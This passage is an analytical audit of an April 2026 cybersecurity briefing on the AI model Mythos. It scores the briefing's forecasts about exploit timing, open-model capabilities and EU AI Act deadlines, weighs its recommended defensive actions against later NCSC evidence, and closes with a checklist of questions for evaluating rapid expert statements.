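**Time from disclosure to attack.** The evidence here is the Zero Day Clock, a project by Sergej Epp, security chief of the company Sysdig, and others. SANS reported its headline result, that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. Version 1.0 variously describes this time as having fallen to "hours", to "minutes" and "toward zero". It also refers to the window between "discovery and weaponization", which is a different interval, because a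 flaw's discoverer may keep it secret for months and a working exploit may never be used.

An average like this can fall even if attackers get no faster. In an invented example, criminals eventually attack ten of each year's flaws, five of them one day after disclosure and five after three years. The average for every year will in the end be

(5 × 1 + 5 × 1,095) / 10 = 548 days,

or 1.5 years. But in April only the five quick attacks on that year's flaws have happened, so the average so far is one day. If the clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, part of the fall since 2019 must have this cause. It may be a small part, since there are good reasons to think attackers really are faster. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, explain that a patch gives attackers a roadmap to the flaw it repairs, and they can then attack everyone who hasn't installed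 it. The briefing makes the same point. Xiao and colleagues also work for Anthropic, so this isn't an independent confirmation, though the mechanism is easy to understand and older than AI. The direction of the claim is probably right, but "hours" is not a figure to plan around without knowing which flaws it covers.

**Open models.** The writers considered what would follow if capabilities comparable to those of Mythos emerged in other leading models within months and in open-weight models within six months to a year. Joyce summarized this without the "if" or the one-year limit, saying the capabilities "will spread to open-source models within months". Attackers were using capable open models by the autumn, but that doesn't show that any of those models could match Mythos on the Firefox test. The one-year period ends in April 2027, and the forecast could still be scored fairly if somebody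 ran that test on the best open model then and decided beforehand what result would count as comparable.

**Undated claims.** Several other forecasts can't be scored. The briefing says that average criminals will "soon, if not already" have abilities that once required a state's resources, and that more large waves of AI-discovered flaws "may occur in rapid sequence". The boldest forecast is in the suggested text for board meetings, which has security chiefs tell directors that the recommended changes "will return risk to pre-Mythos levels". The briefing gives no evidence for this promise, and it doesn't define the level of risk or say how a board could measure it. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the writers' view that the acceleration is permanent.

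The briefing did give a date for one claim. It warned that the EU AI Act would bring in requirements on automated audit, incident reporting and cybersecurity in August 2026, and Lee thought boards especially needed to hear about the legal exposure. That was a fair reading of the law in April. But a July amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that rushed to meet the August date would have spent some of its money more than a year earlier than necessary.

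| Forecast | Date given | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flood of patches | From April | Happened |
| Comparable capability in open models | Six months to a year, after an "if" | Undecided until April 2027 |
| Far more "complex, novel attacks" | None | More attacks, but the NCSC had seen no novel weaknesses |
| Average criminals gain a state's abilities | "Soon, if not already" | Unscorable |
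| The plan returns risk to its earlier level | None | Unscorable |
| New EU duties on AI | August 2026 | Many postponed |

The lead author did make an earlier forecast that can now be checked. In September 2025, Evron and Heather Adkins, Google's security chief, warned that AI that could find and exploit flaws by itself was about six months away. Mythos appeared about seven months later, which makes the forecast impressive, since AI capabilities have often arrived sooner than experts expected. But they were warning about attackers, and Anthropic had the model first. This is also only one forecast, and the forecasters chose to mention it themselves.

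An earlier NCSC forecast is easier to score because it gives a period and a probability. The NCSC judged it highly likely that, up to 2027, AI would increase the volume and impact of break-ins by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". British government analysts use "highly likely" to mean roughly 80 to 90%. On the November evidence, the forecast was close to right, and closer than the briefing, although the briefing's writers had seen Mythos and the NCSC's analysts had not. The November finding is also the NCSC's, so the agency is partly assessing its own forecast. Its analysts also expected that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, but they gave no date for "near term".

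The NCSC has kept to the same format since. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, it considers AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from November, looks ahead to 2028 and lists the kinds of evidence used, including classified intelligence, industry knowledge and academic work. Readers can't check the classified part, but they know who made the judgement, what kinds of source it draws on and what period it covers. A weekend panel could provide the same information in three lines.

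### Was the advice sound?

Advice based on a loose forecast can still be good if it would also have been right under a more modest one. About half of the briefing's 11 actions pass this test easily. Installing patches quickly, keeping an inventory of systems, dividing networks into separate parts, restricting outgoing connections and requiring logins that resist phishing were standard practice before Mythos. According to the NCSC, standard practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen by late November. A company that followed this part of the briefing would have been better protected against the attacks that came, even though the briefing had predicted different ones.

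Other experts gave similar advice at the time. *Mythos AI*, the Center for Internet Security's response to the briefing, reminds security leaders that previously unknown flaws are an old problem and that only their scale might be new. Government Technology's *New Report Details How Mythos AI Makes Cybersecurity Harder* reports that specialists at a SANS webcast the same week told organisations to strengthen their traditional controls, not abandon them. One specialist, Joshua Wright, also suggested that businesses reconsider how much downtime they can accept, since firms often leave critical systems unpatched to avoid an outage.

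The order of the actions is harder to defend. The three involving AI agents come first, all rated "critical". The inventory of systems is seventh and strengthening basic defences is eighth, both with the lower rating "high" and a start date of "this month" instead of "this week". These two actions are meant to catch problems such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs, which is the NCSC's example of a weakness that AI finds within minutes. Elsewhere, the briefing tells security chiefs to focus on the basics now, so a careful reader would not have neglected them, but someone with time only for the table might have.

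There is a case for putting scanning first, as the briefing does. Scanning an organisation's own code is cheap, can begin the same day and is easy to stop, so it needs less evidence than an irreversible measure. It will also matter more if attackers do start to use unknown flaws. But it mainly helps organisations that write software. Most of the minister's 400 hospitals buy theirs, and would gain much more from installing the supplier's patches and keeping ward equipment on a separate network.

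Requiring security staff to use AI agents is the weakest of the recommendations. The briefing describes agents as privileged and "insecure by default", yet staff were to start using them that week, while the work of defending them could start later in the month and take 45 days. The writers did ask for security controls from the outset, and for limits on agents' access to be set before anyone used them near live systems, but a hurried team could easily have followed the dates and skipped these conditions. Their only evidence for making agents compulsory is that optional programmes "have not been shown to overcome cultural barriers", which doesn't show that compulsory ones work. They also concede that most defensive AI isn't mature. In the autumn, the NCSC's David Chismon likewise expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences were not yet reliable.

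Some of the advice conflicts, as the writers acknowledge. Companies should install patches faster, but they should also wait before installing new versions of outside software, in case an attacker has tampered with them. The briefing calls for "nuance" but offers no rule. More useful advice might have been to install security fixes for internet-facing systems at once and hold back routine updates for a few days. The writers also want long-term goals to be no more than a quarter away, but they allow 12 months for the last action, setting up a permanent team that hunts for flaws. They warn that their timetable may be unrealistic, which suggests using the dates to decide what to do first, not as deadlines.

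A different panel might well have produced much the same document. The AIUC-1 Consortium's *After Mythos* (2026), a joint paper from July, is subtitled "Defending at Machine Speed", a phrase that also recurs in the briefing. Its contributors, like the briefing's, represent only themselves. The consortium has more than 200 members, including people from Google Cloud, Cisco and Stanford, and has developed a certification standard for AI agents, so it also has a stake in how worried companies are about them. Because the two groups come from the same profession and were responding to the same announcement, their agreement doesn't provide much independent confirmation.

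### Questions to put to any rapid statement

Most of this audit takes an hour or two and requires just the statement and its publisher's web page. Only the question about what has happened since publication has to wait for events. Someone who must decide the same day should start with the advice that would still be right if the forecasts were wrong.

| Question | Answer for the April 2026 briefing |
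|---|---|
| Which advice holds even if the forecasts fail? | Fast patching, an inventory, separated networks and strong logins. The case for compulsory AI agents is much weaker. |
| Who wrote it, and who only commented? | Three lead authors, more than 60 contributors and more than 250 live editors. There is no record of who changed what. |
| What counted as agreement? | The briefing gives no rule. Contributors let their names appear. |
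| Did members give their own views before they saw a draft? | There is no sign of it. They edited a shared text. |
| Where are the votes and the dissent? | Not in the text or the appendices. Lee mentions an argument over the order of the actions, but not the positions. |
| Who produced the main facts, and has an outsider checked them? | Anthropic produced the exploit figures. Linux and curl maintainers independently saw better AI reports of flaws. |
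| Do important qualifications appear next to the claims? | Not always. The one about damage is in Appendix A. |
| Who gains if readers follow the advice? | Knostic, Anthropic, OpenAI and training providers could. Job titles are public, but the CSA's page has no statement of interests. |
| Could events prove each forecast wrong? | Few of them. Most have no date, no probability or no measure. |
| What has happened since? | Many more patches, and more AI-assisted attacks that were faster and cheaper. The NCSC had seen no novel weaknesses by 24 November. |
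| Would another panel have agreed? | Probably on the basics, but the July paper is weak evidence because both groups drew on similar people and the same announcement. |
| Who will correct it, and when? | The CSA issued version 1.0 after less than three weeks. Lee promised further updates, but the text sets no date for one. |
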